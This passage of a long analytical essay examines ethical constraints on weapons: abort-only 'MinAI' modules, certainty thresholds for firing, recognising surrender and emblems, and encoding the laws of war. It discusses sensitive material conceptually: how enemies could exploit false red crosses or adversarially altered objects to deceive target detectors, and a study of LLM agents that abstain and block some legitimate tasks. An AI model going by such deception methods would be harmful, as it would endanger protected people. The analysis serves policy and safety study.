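|---|---|---|
| What it must interpret | A few symbols, places and behaviours | The laws of war, the rules of engagement, proportionality, and conflicts between them |
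| Errors it can introduce | False aborts | False aborts, and attacks that faulty reasoning approves or requires |
| Distance from human judgement | Short, because people decide on the attack and write the list | Longer, because the machine's reasoning comes between people's rules and the attack |

They argue that armed forces have a moral duty to develop MinAI because it could save lives with existing technology, while normal targeting procedures keep the risks under control. They call MaxAI "supererogatory", meaning that it may do good but goes beyond what duty requires. It might even be unethical, because complex reasoning can introduce fatal errors of its own and people cannot easily question or explain a deep-learning system's conclusions. Operators who leave hard decisions to a machine may also lose the skill of making them.

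The core argument for MinAI is that a module that can only cancel attacks cannot add one. If people order the same attacks with the module as without it, every attack that reaches its target would have reached it anyway, so a MinAI missile that fails to detect a red cross does no more damage than an ordinary missile would have.

However, people may order different attacks when a weapon has an abort module. A commander who trusts the module might approve a strike near a hospital that would otherwise have seemed too risky. Galliott and Scholz raise overreliance as an objection only to more advanced systems, but it applies to MinAI as well. Testers could check for this effect by giving planners the same cases with and without the module and comparing how many strikes they approve.

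The line between duty and option is harder to defend. Galliott and Scholz want to prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. A passenger train carries no protected symbol and isn't surrendering, so a weapon that followed only the short list would not abort. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents. In the vast majority, people had either missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for combatants. Most civilians wear no emblem, so a weapon that looked only for emblems, listed places and surrender would probably have failed to catch many of these errors.

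An engineer could lengthen the list without building MaxAI. A missile that aborted when it detected a train, a crowd or a child would need better perception than MinAI requires, but it still could not start an attack. Galliott and Scholz's two categories combine how much a machine must interpret with whether it can require lethal action. Their best argument for caution concerns the power to require an attack. If a longer list would save more lives without causing too many false aborts, the reasons that make MinAI a duty also apply to the longer list. Galliott and Scholz partly allow for this, since they expect the abilities behind the list to improve as AI does.

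One claimed benefit of MaxAI, which no abort-only weapon can offer, is that it would ensure "ethically obligatory" attacks take place. The law of war offers little support for this category, since it does not oblige combatants to strike every lawful target. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that armed forces often refrain for moral, practical or operational reasons. A machine that treated permitted attacks as obligatory would remove that restraint. There can still be a moral duty to attack, for instance to stop a battery that is about to shell a town, but people can order that attack without a weapon that works out the duty for itself.

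Galliott and Scholz also doubted that computers small enough for a disposable weapon would be powerful enough for MaxAI. AI has advanced so quickly since 2018 that this is now a weak reason to stop at the minimal design. Their worry about reasoning that nobody can check is now a stronger reason.

### When an abort does harm

A missile that turns away still has to come down somewhere. Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, weighs about 1,300 kilograms and carries a 450-kilogram warhead. If its sensors first recognised an emblem a kilometre from the target, it would have less than four seconds left at its cruising speed of roughly 270 metres per second. In a city, there may be no empty ground within that distance. Planners would have to choose a failsafe for each attack, and some routes might not have a safe one.

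A missile that aborts without destroying itself could also leave a live warhead near civilians or let the enemy study its design. Two missiles that came down in the wrong place illustrate these risks, although both apparently failed rather than aborting deliberately. Janes' *MBDA cruise missile falls short in Iraq* describes wreckage found in northern Iraq in March 2021 after a Storm Shadow, or the French version, SCALP, apparently failed to reach its target. In 2023 Russian forces obtained a largely intact Storm Shadow in Ukraine. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow missile falls into Russian hands* says the missile's targeting electronics would be the most valuable part for anyone examining it.

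An abort also leaves the target intact. If the trucks are taking rockets to a battery that will fire tonight, the people under those rockets bear the cost of a false abort. The module is therefore worthwhile on balance only if:

q × d × B > (1 − q) × f × C

Here q is the share of attacks in which something protected is unexpectedly present, and d is the chance that the weapon detects it. B is the harm that a correct abort prevents, minus any harm the abort itself causes. f is the chance that the weapon aborts a lawful attack, and C is the harm that such a false abort causes.

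In an invented example, five of 1,000 attacks would unexpectedly hit something protected, and the weapon detects four of them and aborts. It also aborts 2% of the other 995, or about 20 attacks. With five false aborts for every correct one, the module is worthwhile only if a correct abort prevents more than five times as much harm as a false one causes. That may well be true if a correct abort spares a full hospital and a false one spares a lightly loaded truck, but not if the correct abort spares a nearly empty clinic and the false one spares a missile launcher aimed at a city. Someone who thinks killing patients is worse than failing to prevent other deaths would accept more false aborts than this calculation allows.

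There is still a case for MinAI, but the duty to fit it depends on error rates and the mission. A moral requirement to fit it to every weapon, roughly what Galliott and Scholz want, is too strong until someone has measured those rates.

Their answer to enemies who shoot at the weapon also overlooks soldiers who are close to protected people. They reason that a humanitarian site would not fire in self-defence, so a module damaged by the target was not needed. In the convoy case, soldiers beside the trucks could fire at the incoming missile and damage its sensors while the patients nearby did nothing.

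### Abort functions in existing weapons

Storm Shadow has a simple abort function. Planners program the target before take-off, and after launch nobody can steer the missile, change its target or order it to destroy itself. The War Zone explains that near the end of the flight, an infrared seeker compares the scene with images the planners loaded. If the missile can't find its target and the risk of collateral damage is high, it can fly to a crash point instead.

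Storm Shadow's response to a failed target match is operational morality, because its designers foresaw the failure and fixed the response in advance. The missile checks whether the building in front of it matches its stored image. It does not check whether an ambulance has stopped outside, so the attack can still be wrongful even if the match is perfect. In MinAI's terms, Storm Shadow has a failsafe but no list of protected things.

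In October 2002, a fault in a test range's equipment ended a missile's flight, although nothing was wrong with the missile or the target. According to FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability*, a transmitter at the China Lake test range in California drifted off its frequency, and the missile lost contact with it. The safety rules for the trials triggered a termination command after more than four seconds without communication. The rule applied only to the trials, where ending a flight was far safer than letting a missile stray, but in combat such a rule would have turned the same fault into a false abort.

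Brimstone, a much smaller British missile, limits its attacks by area. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington explains that the original version can search a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles, using radar images and target-recognition software. If it finds no target there, it can destroy itself. In this mode it is an autonomous weapon, because no person picks the particular vehicle. Its restraint is still operational, because it relies on planners to draw a box that contains no school buses. The Royal Air Force could not use this version in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a human in the loop, and in 2008 it introduced one that a person could guide with a laser.

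Some landmines have an even simpler check. Galliott and Scholz point out that the United States never ratified the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, and turned instead to mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. The timer protects a child who walks through the field years after the war, but not the day after soldiers lay the mines. It belongs at the bottom of the scale, close to an ordinary safety lock, because it responds only to the passage of time.

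Other systems recognise protected people and objects but cannot stop an attack. The best documented is Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid whose developers built on MinAI from the start of the project in 2018. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, explain that it looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. It alerts an operator when a person or object is off limits, but the operator makes the decision. It is based on a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Athena AI is the closest of these systems to functional morality because it assesses people and objects that nobody has listed in advance. But it has almost no autonomy, which is Wallach and Allen's other axis.

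It is unclear whether such alerts change what soldiers do. Stephen Bornstein, the company's founder, says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that Athena led to faster and more lawful decisions when Australia's defence science agency tested it in a targeting exercise. He gives no figures and has an interest in the result.

The more detailed evidence is less encouraging. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short films each of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels imitating Athena's. The labels made no statistically significant difference.

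In the sharper footage from one series, the published estimates imply (assuming an ordinary logistic model) that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. On these estimates, most cadets would have shot someone holding a camera, and a correct label did not reliably stop them. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

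These results give some support for using an abort function instead of an alert, because a soldier cannot ignore a weapon that will not fire. But the cadets ignored wrong labels as well as correct ones. An automatic abort would turn a wrong label into a false abort, so it needs more accurate recognition than an advisory system does.

Other software checks for protected places before an attack. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework requires operators to search selected data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. This is also operational morality, and it depends on the quality of the data. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school next to a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according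 to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). A list of protected coordinates in the planners' software or the missile could have spared the school only if the list recorded the building as a school.

A full MinAI missile would combine Athena's recognition with Storm Shadow's ability to turn away. Fitting the module to an existing missile would require a new legal review, but armed forces have had years to begin. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* finds that the US Department of Defense still does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and that protected emblems appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background noise. It proposes pass/fail tests that an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. These tests would be an inexpensive way to begin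 measuring the error rates that the case for MinAI depends on.

### Active shields

A related idea is to build weapons that can fire only in answer to aggression. The engineer Eric Drexler discussed such "active shields" in 1987, observing that defence had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack. Better sensors and computers might make it possible to build weapons that could only defend. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the idea to a possible future in which advanced AI gives the United States overwhelming military power. Rivals might start a war before they became helpless. They would have less reason to do so if American weapons could not carry out a first strike, meaning a pre-emptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

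A MinAI weapon attacks unless it detects something protected, while an active shield stays locked unless it detects an attack. If the sensors fail, a MinAI weapon's strike therefore goes ahead, whereas a country that relies on a shield may have no defence.

Patell and Guest class active shields as speculative and set demanding conditions for them. Rivals would have to be able to verify that the weapons had the constraint, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States was not secretly building replacements without it. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since an aggressor could otherwise use its other weapons. An imperfect guarantee would still help if a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail.

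The hardest part is turning "aggression" into a signal a machine can detect. The shield's owner could fake an incoming attack to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. Patell and Guest add that each government would push for criteria it privately knew how to fool, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

Even accurate sensors could not establish whether an attack was aggression. A radar can detect a missile crossing a border, but the missile might be a stray, a reply to an earlier attack, or the work of a third country. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, distinguishes the principles for going to war, such as just cause, right intent and last resort, from the rules for fighting it, which other researchers hope to build into weapons. Aggression belongs with the first group. It depends on who started the conflict and why, so it is not visible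 in the way a red cross is.

A weapon restricted to defense could also help an aggressor. For example, an invading army could protect its invasion with interceptors that fire only at incoming missiles. The book chapter *Jus in bello AI is not just another weapon* likewise calls the boundary between defensive and offensive uses "permeable".

Patell and Guest suggest geofencing as an easier constraint, because the weapon has to establish only where it is. They give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This seems much more practical than detecting aggression, and it is plainly operational morality. But a Minuteman that could never enter a rival's airspace could not retaliate against that rival, so it would no longer deter a nuclear attack. If the geofence were lifted after an attack, the weapon would still need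 a reliable signal of aggression. Geofencing would suit shorter-range weapons better, such as interceptors that work only over their owner's territory.

Permissive action links, the locks on American nuclear weapons, show that states will accept technical limits on their most important weapons. The locks stop individuals from firing without authorisation, but not a government that has decided to fire, which an active shield would have to stop.

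## Recognising what must not be attacked

A weapon that spares a hospital has to detect the hospital first, whereas a permissive action link checks only whether someone has entered the right code. Every constraint on such a weapon's conduct depends on its sensor data, so distinction is largely a problem of perception for a machine.

The robot's perception system gives each potential target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ (lambda). To pass the certainty check in Arkin's governor, λ must reach τ (tau), the preset threshold for that class. Arkin's group did not settle how the robot would combine its own sensor data with outside intelligence to update λ. They explicitly assumed that engineers would find ways to distinguish targets accurately and measure uncertainty reliably, despite the confusion of battle.

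### How certain a weapon should be

One way to choose τ is to compare the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, W the cost of a wrongful engagement, and A the cost of a false abort. If the weapon fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × A. Firing is therefore no worse than holding back when:

(1 − p) × W ≤ p × A

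This rearranges to:

p ≥ W / (W + A)

| Cost of a wrongful engagement | Threshold for firing |
|---|---|
| Same as a false abort | 0.5 |
| 9 times a false abort | 0.9 |
| 99 times a false abort | 0.99 |
| 999 times a false abort | 0.999 |

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that 99% of the targets to which the software assigns 0.99 are lawful. If only 90% are, 1,000 attacks at that level will include 100 on unlawful targets instead of 10, and the software's output will look the same in both cases. Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Software calibrated on tanks in open country may assign probabilities that are much too high in a city.

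Arkin's λ also differs slightly from p. Suppose the software is 99% certain that a man is an enemy soldier, but 5% of the enemy soldiers in the area have surrendered or been wounded. Without further evidence about this man, the probability that he is a lawful target is only about 94%.

The formula also needs an agreed value for W relative to A, and there isn't one. The ratio changes from target to target, because a false abort is worse when the trucks carry rockets than when they carry blankets. A single threshold fixed before the mission will be too strict for some trucks and too lax for others.

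Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", and has a similar rule for homes, schools and other normally civilian buildings, but it gives no number for how much doubt counts. If any doubt were enough to forbid an attack, τ would be 1 and no weapon could fire. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because it contradicts how states have long fought, and note that the treaty's negotiators never settled how much doubt is too much. Britain's military manual refers to "substantial doubt". American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty", while a 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Programmers have to turn these phrases, which officers can work with as written, into numbers.

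Schmitt and Schauss, who are both military lawyers, propose a comparison instead of a fixed level. An attack is lawful when the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing that harm. Both probabilities include the chance that the weapon destroys what it hits. If that chance is the same for lawful and unlawful targets, it cancels out, and the condition becomes:

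p > H / (n × E + H)

Here H is the value of the harm if the target turns out to be protected, E is the value of the desired effect, and n measures how far destroying the target would bring that effect about. If n is 1, this is the same formula as before, with H as W and E as A. Suppose H is nine times E. The attacker then needs more than 90% certainty to strike an insurgent commander whose death would cripple the group, where n is 1. If a deputy would soon take over and n is only 0.2, the requirement rises to about 98%.

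On this view, the more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may have about whether it is the right one. The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, accepts this up to a point. But he thinks killing an innocent person is worse than sparing someone who may go on to kill one, so the required certainty should rise quickly as the target's value falls. This corresponds to a larger W in the formula.

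Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, because nobody can express the value of an attack precisely. A commander can heed that warning when deliberating, but a weapon with a threshold applies a formula mechanically every time. Whoever sets the threshold τ also chooses how much worse to treat a wrongful engagement than a false abort, even if nobody writes that ratio down. A threshold of 0.95 treats a wrongful engagement as 19 times as bad. It would be better to state the ratio so that people can argue about it.

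### Why most aborts could be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it aborts, if protected objects are rare. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 strikes, five of them with something protected unexpectedly present, but with a slightly better detector. It catches 90% of these cases and again raises a false alarm in 2% of the other strikes. On average, the results are:

| | Weapon aborts | Weapon attacks |
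|---|---|---|
| Something protected is present | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing protected is present | 19.9 | 975.1 |

Only 4.5 of about 24 aborts (18%) are correct. A commander who reviewed the log would find that the weapon had disobeyed a lawful order in the rest.

Aborting after an alarm can still be the right policy. The probability that the strike is lawful is then about 82%, well below the 99% threshold that applies when W is 99 times A. At that ratio, 1,000 strikes without the detector would do as much harm as 495 false aborts, and using the detector would reduce this to the equivalent of about 69.

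A commander may still switch off the abort function. Someone in charge of 200 such strikes should expect about four false aborts and has a 41% chance of never seeing a correct one. False aborts are also easier to notice than correct ones. A launcher that escaped may be shelling friendly troops by evening, whereas a missile that correctly dives into a field leaves no sign of the patients it would have killed. And false aborts endanger the commander's own side, while wrongful engagements mostly kill strangers.

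Engineers could probably make the module more tolerable to use by reducing its false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of aborts that are correct from 18% to 69%, while eliminating missed detections would raise it only to 20%. A commander could also reserve the module for places where unexpected protected objects are common. If 50 of the 1,000 strikes involved one, 70% of the original detector's aborts would be correct. However, planners seldom know that rate in advance, and a module that runs only where they expect surprises would not protect an unexpected hospital in a quiet district.

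### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

Protective emblems such as the red cross have standard shapes, but Devitt and colleagues point out that dust, cloud or darkness can hide them, and that their colours may not stand out to an infrared sensor. A person's status is usually harder to establish, because legal protection often depends on what the person is doing or what has happened to them.

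Sharkey doubted in 2012 that machines could recognise what must not be attacked. He argued that their sensors could detect a human being but reveal little else, and that the machines lacked the common sense to interpret a battlefield. Programmers also had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since Protocol I defines a civilian negatively, as someone who isn't a combatant. His example was Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives onto the source. It checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, but it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

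Some of this is out of date. Cameras and software can now detect much more than whether a person is present, and a machine that learns from labelled examples doesn't need a written definition of a civilian. But someone has to label the examples, so the objection still applies when the labellers cannot know the answer or disagree about it.

Surrender is probably the easiest of the difficult cases to recognise, because people who surrender usually want others to notice. Software can look for raised hands. It will have more trouble when soldiers drop their rifles without knowing that a drone is overhead, or when they wave a white cloth and the drone's infrared camera does not show its colour.

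Wounds are harder to recognise, because a soldier who lies still may be unconscious or waiting in ambush, and an ambusher remains a lawful target. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) proposed training software on drone footage to recognise wounded and surrendering people from their posture. Their sample images, from YouTube, show wounded or dead soldiers alongside others who are hiding. Hinck and colleagues described how to collect the data and choose a model, but did not build or test one.

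They also suggested reversing the task, so that the weapon would recognise fighters and spare everyone else. Manufacturers would fit every portable firearm with a radio tag, and the weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. As Hinck and colleagues recognise, every country would have to cooperate and refit its existing rifles. Few armies would agree, because a tag that lets an enemy weapon identify a soldier also helps it find him. The weapon would also mistake any fighter with an untagged rifle for a civilian.

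Civilians who take part in fighting are the most difficult case. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. A sharper camera would show the digging in more detail but not its purpose. Lawyers also disagree about how long such a person remains a lawful target, and about whether every member of an armed group is a lawful target or only those with a continuous combat role. Two governments could therefore label the same video differently, each correctly under its own view of the law, and train detectors that classify the same person differently.

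Arkin replies that people also struggle to identify legitimate targets in the fog of war, and that future robots may do better. The evidence for human error is strong. Devitt and colleagues report that soldiers often inferred hostile intent from behaviour they had misread, and that the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen hit hospitals displaying a red crescent, mostly in strikes arranged at short notice. These errors show that there is room for improvement, but not that machines would provide it. A detector trained on soldiers' past judgements could also learn their mistakes.

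ICRAC opposes autonomous weapons, but it accepts that the principle of distinction cannot require machines to be flawless or forbid a responsible commander from taking some risk of a mistake. It expects the argument to be about what machines can do and how much risk is acceptable. In the formula's terms, that is an argument about p and W.

Another reply is that distinction depends on how people use a weapon. *Out of the loop*, by the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher, argues that many autonomous weapons would be unlawful only if someone misused them. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a similar point with a weapon much like Sharkey's Harpy, a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source. If the missile hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed, and the fault lies with whoever launched it where civilians were transmitting. A weapon's reliability must therefore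 be judged separately for each task, place and user.

This is a good answer to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law, but it makes testing more demanding. If reliability depends on the setting, a detector's good performance in the desert is little evidence of how it will perform in a town, and a threshold that suits an expert crew may be unsafe for a new one.

Recent research has made more progress on detecting bodies than on recognising a person's legal status. *FlyPose* (2026) describes software that runs on board a drone at heights of up to 40 metres. It finds people in the video and estimates the positions of their joints, and its developers trained it for the unusual postures that appear in footage from above. Other software would have to interpret those postures, because FlyPose represents raised arms only as a set of points. A weapon flying higher or diving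 at full speed would also have a much worse view.

*Video-Based Performance Evaluation for ECR Drills in Synthetic Training Environments* (2025), a study of soldiers practising how to enter and clear a room, found that a standard detector was less accurate on soldiers because public datasets contain few of them. The researchers had to retrain it on their own images. If software struggles to detect soldiers in a training room, it may well do worse with wounded soldiers lying in mud.

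The closest work on recognising the wounded is about rescue. *ATRACT* (2026) presents a drone system to help medics decide which casualties to treat first. A rescue drone can reasonably send a medic to check on someone who turns out to be unhurt. A weapon that classified people as wounded as readily would abort many more attacks by mistake, so its designers could not simply copy the rescue drone's settings. A commander would need to know how often a particular weapon misses surrendering or wounded people and how often it spares others by mistake, and none of this work reports either rate.

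### False emblems and deceived sensors

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Galliott and Scholz describe using a false red cross to avert a lawful attack as perfidy. Strictly, perfidy means feigning protected status to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A separate rule bans putting the emblem on an arms depot. Both practices make real emblems less convincing.

The threshold formula shows why a false emblem would be so useful to an enemy. If W is 99 times A, the weapon should abort unless the probability that its target is lawful is at least 0.99. Suppose half the red crosses in a war are false, and the weapon has no other evidence about a building that displays one. The probability that the building is a lawful target is then 0.5, so the weapon should abort. False emblems would keep working until 99% of all emblems were false. The more weight a weapon gives to protecting hospitals,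 the more an enemy gains by disguising a depot as one.

Hinck and colleagues worry about misuse of their own proposal, which would add radio and radar signals to the painted emblem. People can photograph a misused flag but may never notice a misused signal, and a drone that turns away might not report why. Hinck and colleagues therefore suggest digital certificates like those that authenticate websites, which the Red Cross could issue and revoke. A certificate could prove that an emblem is authentic, but it could not show whether a hospital has rockets in its basement.

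Deception can also endanger protected people. Hinck and colleagues note that interference with the signals could leave a hospital open to attack. They add that an armed force could disable the recognition feature in its own weapons and blame a software failure. That claim would be hard to disprove because real failures would also happen.

Researchers have also altered objects so that image-recognition software misreads them. In 2018, Galliott and Scholz compared two such experiments with stop signs. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues had tested a classifier, which labels an image that has already been cropped, and it mistook every altered sign for a speed-limit sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues then tried such signs on a detector, which has to find the sign in a wider scene, and it recognised them every time. Galliott and Scholz concluded that it was hard to imagine anything that would defeat a detector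 from every angle, at every distance and in all lighting, but they called for further research.

This reassurance did not hold up. Lu and colleagues had limited their claim to the present, writing in their title that detectors "aren't (currently)" fooled. In 2018 members of the first team reported that altered signs could also fool a detector, both in a laboratory and outdoors. In 2022 Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini wrote in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that until recently people had scarcely considered deliberate deception of autonomous weapons a serious possibility, but that maturing techniques were changing this. The test Galliott and Scholz set was also too easy to pass, because an enemy needs to defeat a detector only in the conditions that hold when the weapon arrives, not in all conditions.

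The damage from deceiving a weapon depends on what the weapon can do. A missile that can only abort is no worse than an ordinary one when deceived, but a deceived autonomous weapon may select the protected object as a target when no human chose it. Galliott and Scholz want to publish the recognition software and its training images so that researchers everywhere can test and strengthen them. That would probably expose weaknesses sooner, but enemies could study the same material.

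### Weapons that wait when unsure

So far the weapon could only fire or hold back for good, but Arkin's robot can also move to get a better view. Suppose that another look would settle whether the target is lawful, but that the target might escape in the meantime, and let D be the expected loss from that risk. The weapon should then look again whenever D is less than both (1 − p) × W and p × A.

A second look can be worthwhile even when the certainty is already above the threshold. If W is 99 times A and p is 0.995, firing is better than aborting, but its expected loss is still about half that of a false abort. A drone should circle the convoy for another minute if the loss from the delay would be smaller than that. The second look is worth less if it might leave some doubt.

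Software engineers have begun to build this kind of caution into AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and payment systems. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the usual tests teach agents to guess. An agent that invents a missing detail and happens to be right gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none. Scoring a weapon only on targets destroyed would reward guessing in the same way.

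Their remedy, "informed abstention", blocks the agent's next action when the agent lacks a detail that the action requires, confirmation that the situation is as it assumes, or permission for a step with serious consequences. The agent then asks for the detail, makes one limited check or hands the decision to a person, and the system records why the agent paused. In the convoy case, the drone's information is twenty minutes old, so it would make one more pass to check what stands beside the trucks, and hold its fire if it still could not tell.

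Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the approach on 144 scenarios with seven families of models. It blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, and scored between 75% and 92% for usability on tasks the agent was authorised to carry out. The blocking rate is close to the 90% in the invented example of 1,000 strikes. But if the usability score is roughly the share of legitimate tasks that went ahead, the false alarm rate was between 8% and 25%, rather than the 2% in the example. A weapon with those rates would make between 80 and 250 false aborts in the 1,000 strikes, and at most about one abort in 19 would be correct. The experiment involved office and computing tasks rather than images or weapons, so it is only a warning about how many legitimate actions a cautious system might block. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that designers can adjust the balance between safety and usability,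 so they face the same choice as whoever sets τ.

Pausing is also easier for an office agent than for a weapon. A cruise missile cannot stop in mid-air to wait for instructions, and jamming may prevent a drone from handing the decision to anyone. Such a weapon needs a default for when time runs out, and MinAI's default is to attack. A drone with fuel to spare can wait instead, if waiting will reveal the answer. It could circle above the man digging beside the road until he lowered either a bomb or a water pipe into the hole.

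## Turning the laws of war into rules a machine can check

A drone that has correctly recognised a hospital still needs a rule about what to do next. The law forbids attacking a hospital unless it has lost its protection. For civilian hospitals, this rule comes from Articles 18 and 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. A programmer needs several steps to turn this short rule into conditions a program can evaluate, and each step can lose part of the law.

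### One rule on its way into code

The crudest rule would have the weapon withhold fire whenever the target is a hospital. This omits a legal exception, since the law may permit an attack if fighters launch rockets from the roof and ignore a warning. The weapon would hold fire even then. A commander might accept that, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but an enemy who learned of the rule could protect its rockets by placing them on hospitals.

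SLEEC rules (short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) can carry exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, write them with the words IF, THEN and UNLESS. In that format, the hospital rule might look like this:

- IF the target is a hospital THEN withhold fire
- UNLESS people are using it for acts harmful to the enemy IN WHICH CASE withhold fire AND ask the commander to give a warning
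- UNLESS they have ignored a warning IN WHICH CASE pass the attack to the remaining checks

The last line applies only if the conditions in the earlier lines are also met, so a warning alone cannot remove protection from a hospital that has done nothing to lose it. The line ends with "the remaining checks" because losing protection lifts the ban on attack but does not create a duty to attack. The patients inside still count in the proportionality assessment.

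Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. The weapon withholds fire in three of them and lets the attack continue in the other five. In four of those five, the software has not labelled the target a hospital, so the rule has no effect.

A programmer could define "hospital" by a list of coordinates, a red cross on the roof, or signs that people are receiving treatment. The list would miss a clinic that opened last week in a school basement, and the emblem test would miss any hospital without an emblem. Signs of treatment would cover more places, but the programmer would then have to decide whether a dentist's surgery counts. Additional Protocol I protects "medical units", a wider term that includes blood transfusion centres and medical stores, so a weapon that checks only for hospitals would miss some protected sites.

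The Convention does not define "acts harmful to the enemy", but it lists two things that do not count: nursing wounded soldiers, and the presence of small arms taken from those soldiers and not yet handed in. Drone footage of an orderly carrying rifles through the front door therefore does not show that the hospital has lost its protection. If a programmer replaced the legal phrase with "weapons present", the machine would wrongly conclude that it had.

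The warning is even harder to encode. It must set a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases", and protection ends only if the warning goes unheeded. An entry such as "warning given: yes" does not record whether the hospital received the warning, how long the staff had, or whether the harmful acts continued afterwards. It also does not show whether a time limit was appropriate, which it may not be when soldiers are under fire from the hospital.

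Someone also has to choose a number for "reasonable". De Sanctis and colleagues had a similar problem with a care robot that closes the door for privacy unless the room is "too warm", which their code defines as 26°C or above. Choosing the wrong temperature would make a patient uncomfortable, but some patients may die if thirty minutes is the wrong time limit for a hospital with 200 of them.

The entry can also go out of date. Suppose the fighters leave after the warning and a different group arrives a month later. If the entry still reads "yes", the weapon could treat the hospital as unprotected without a new warning. A safer design would restore the hospital's protection after a set time unless a person renews the entry.

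Three later methods apply rules of this kind at different times:

| Method | What goes in | What the software checks | When | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ontology | Mission orders and constraints | Whether any branch of the mission breaks a constraint | Before launch | Sample missions, partly in simulation |
| SLEEC enforcement | Rules and current sensor readings | Which obligation applies now | While the system runs | Simulated conditions and one demonstration on a care robot |
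| AULA | Legal clauses and a proposed action | Whether the clauses allow the action | Before each action | Simulations under way, no results yet |

### Checking the mission before launch

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School start from the mission order, because navies already control human crews with such orders. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a set of goals with branches between them. Each goal can have one branch for success, one for final failure, and one for when the vehicle recognises that continuing would break a constraint. The constraint branch is useful because a vehicle that is about to do something unlawful often needs a different next step from one with a broken engine.

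Software then translates the order into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things such as vehicles, goals and constraints, and the relations between them. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a conference talk by Brutzman and Blais (2020), gives the example of a drone that searches for a sailor who has fallen overboard. The drone goes to the search area if the launch succeeds, and moves to a goal called "failure diagnosis" if the launch fails or would violate a constraint. A query lists the branches of every goal, so an officer can find a missing branch before launch.

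According to Brutzman and colleagues, the ontology supports proofs of three things:

- the chosen vehicles can carry out the mission's goals
- no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint
- at least some runs might achieve the goals

The last proof catches an order with so many constraints that the mission could never succeed.

The check depends on what people enter into the ontology, which records whether a vehicle "can identify" an imminent breach of a constraint. If an engineer enters that a drone can identify hospitals, the proof treats this as a fact. The model also doesn't contain the meaning of each constraint, which is explained in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. Brutzman and colleagues are open about both assumptions. The check can therefore confirm that the order contains a hospital constraint and a response to it, but it can't confirm that the drone can identify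 a hospital.

The ontology language, OWL, can also hide a gap in an order, because it treats unstated facts as unknown rather than false. Suppose every lethal goal must have a human confirmation, and an order lists none for one goal. The software may infer that an unnamed confirmation exists instead of reporting an error. Brutzman and colleagues knew of this general problem and were exploring another language that avoids it.

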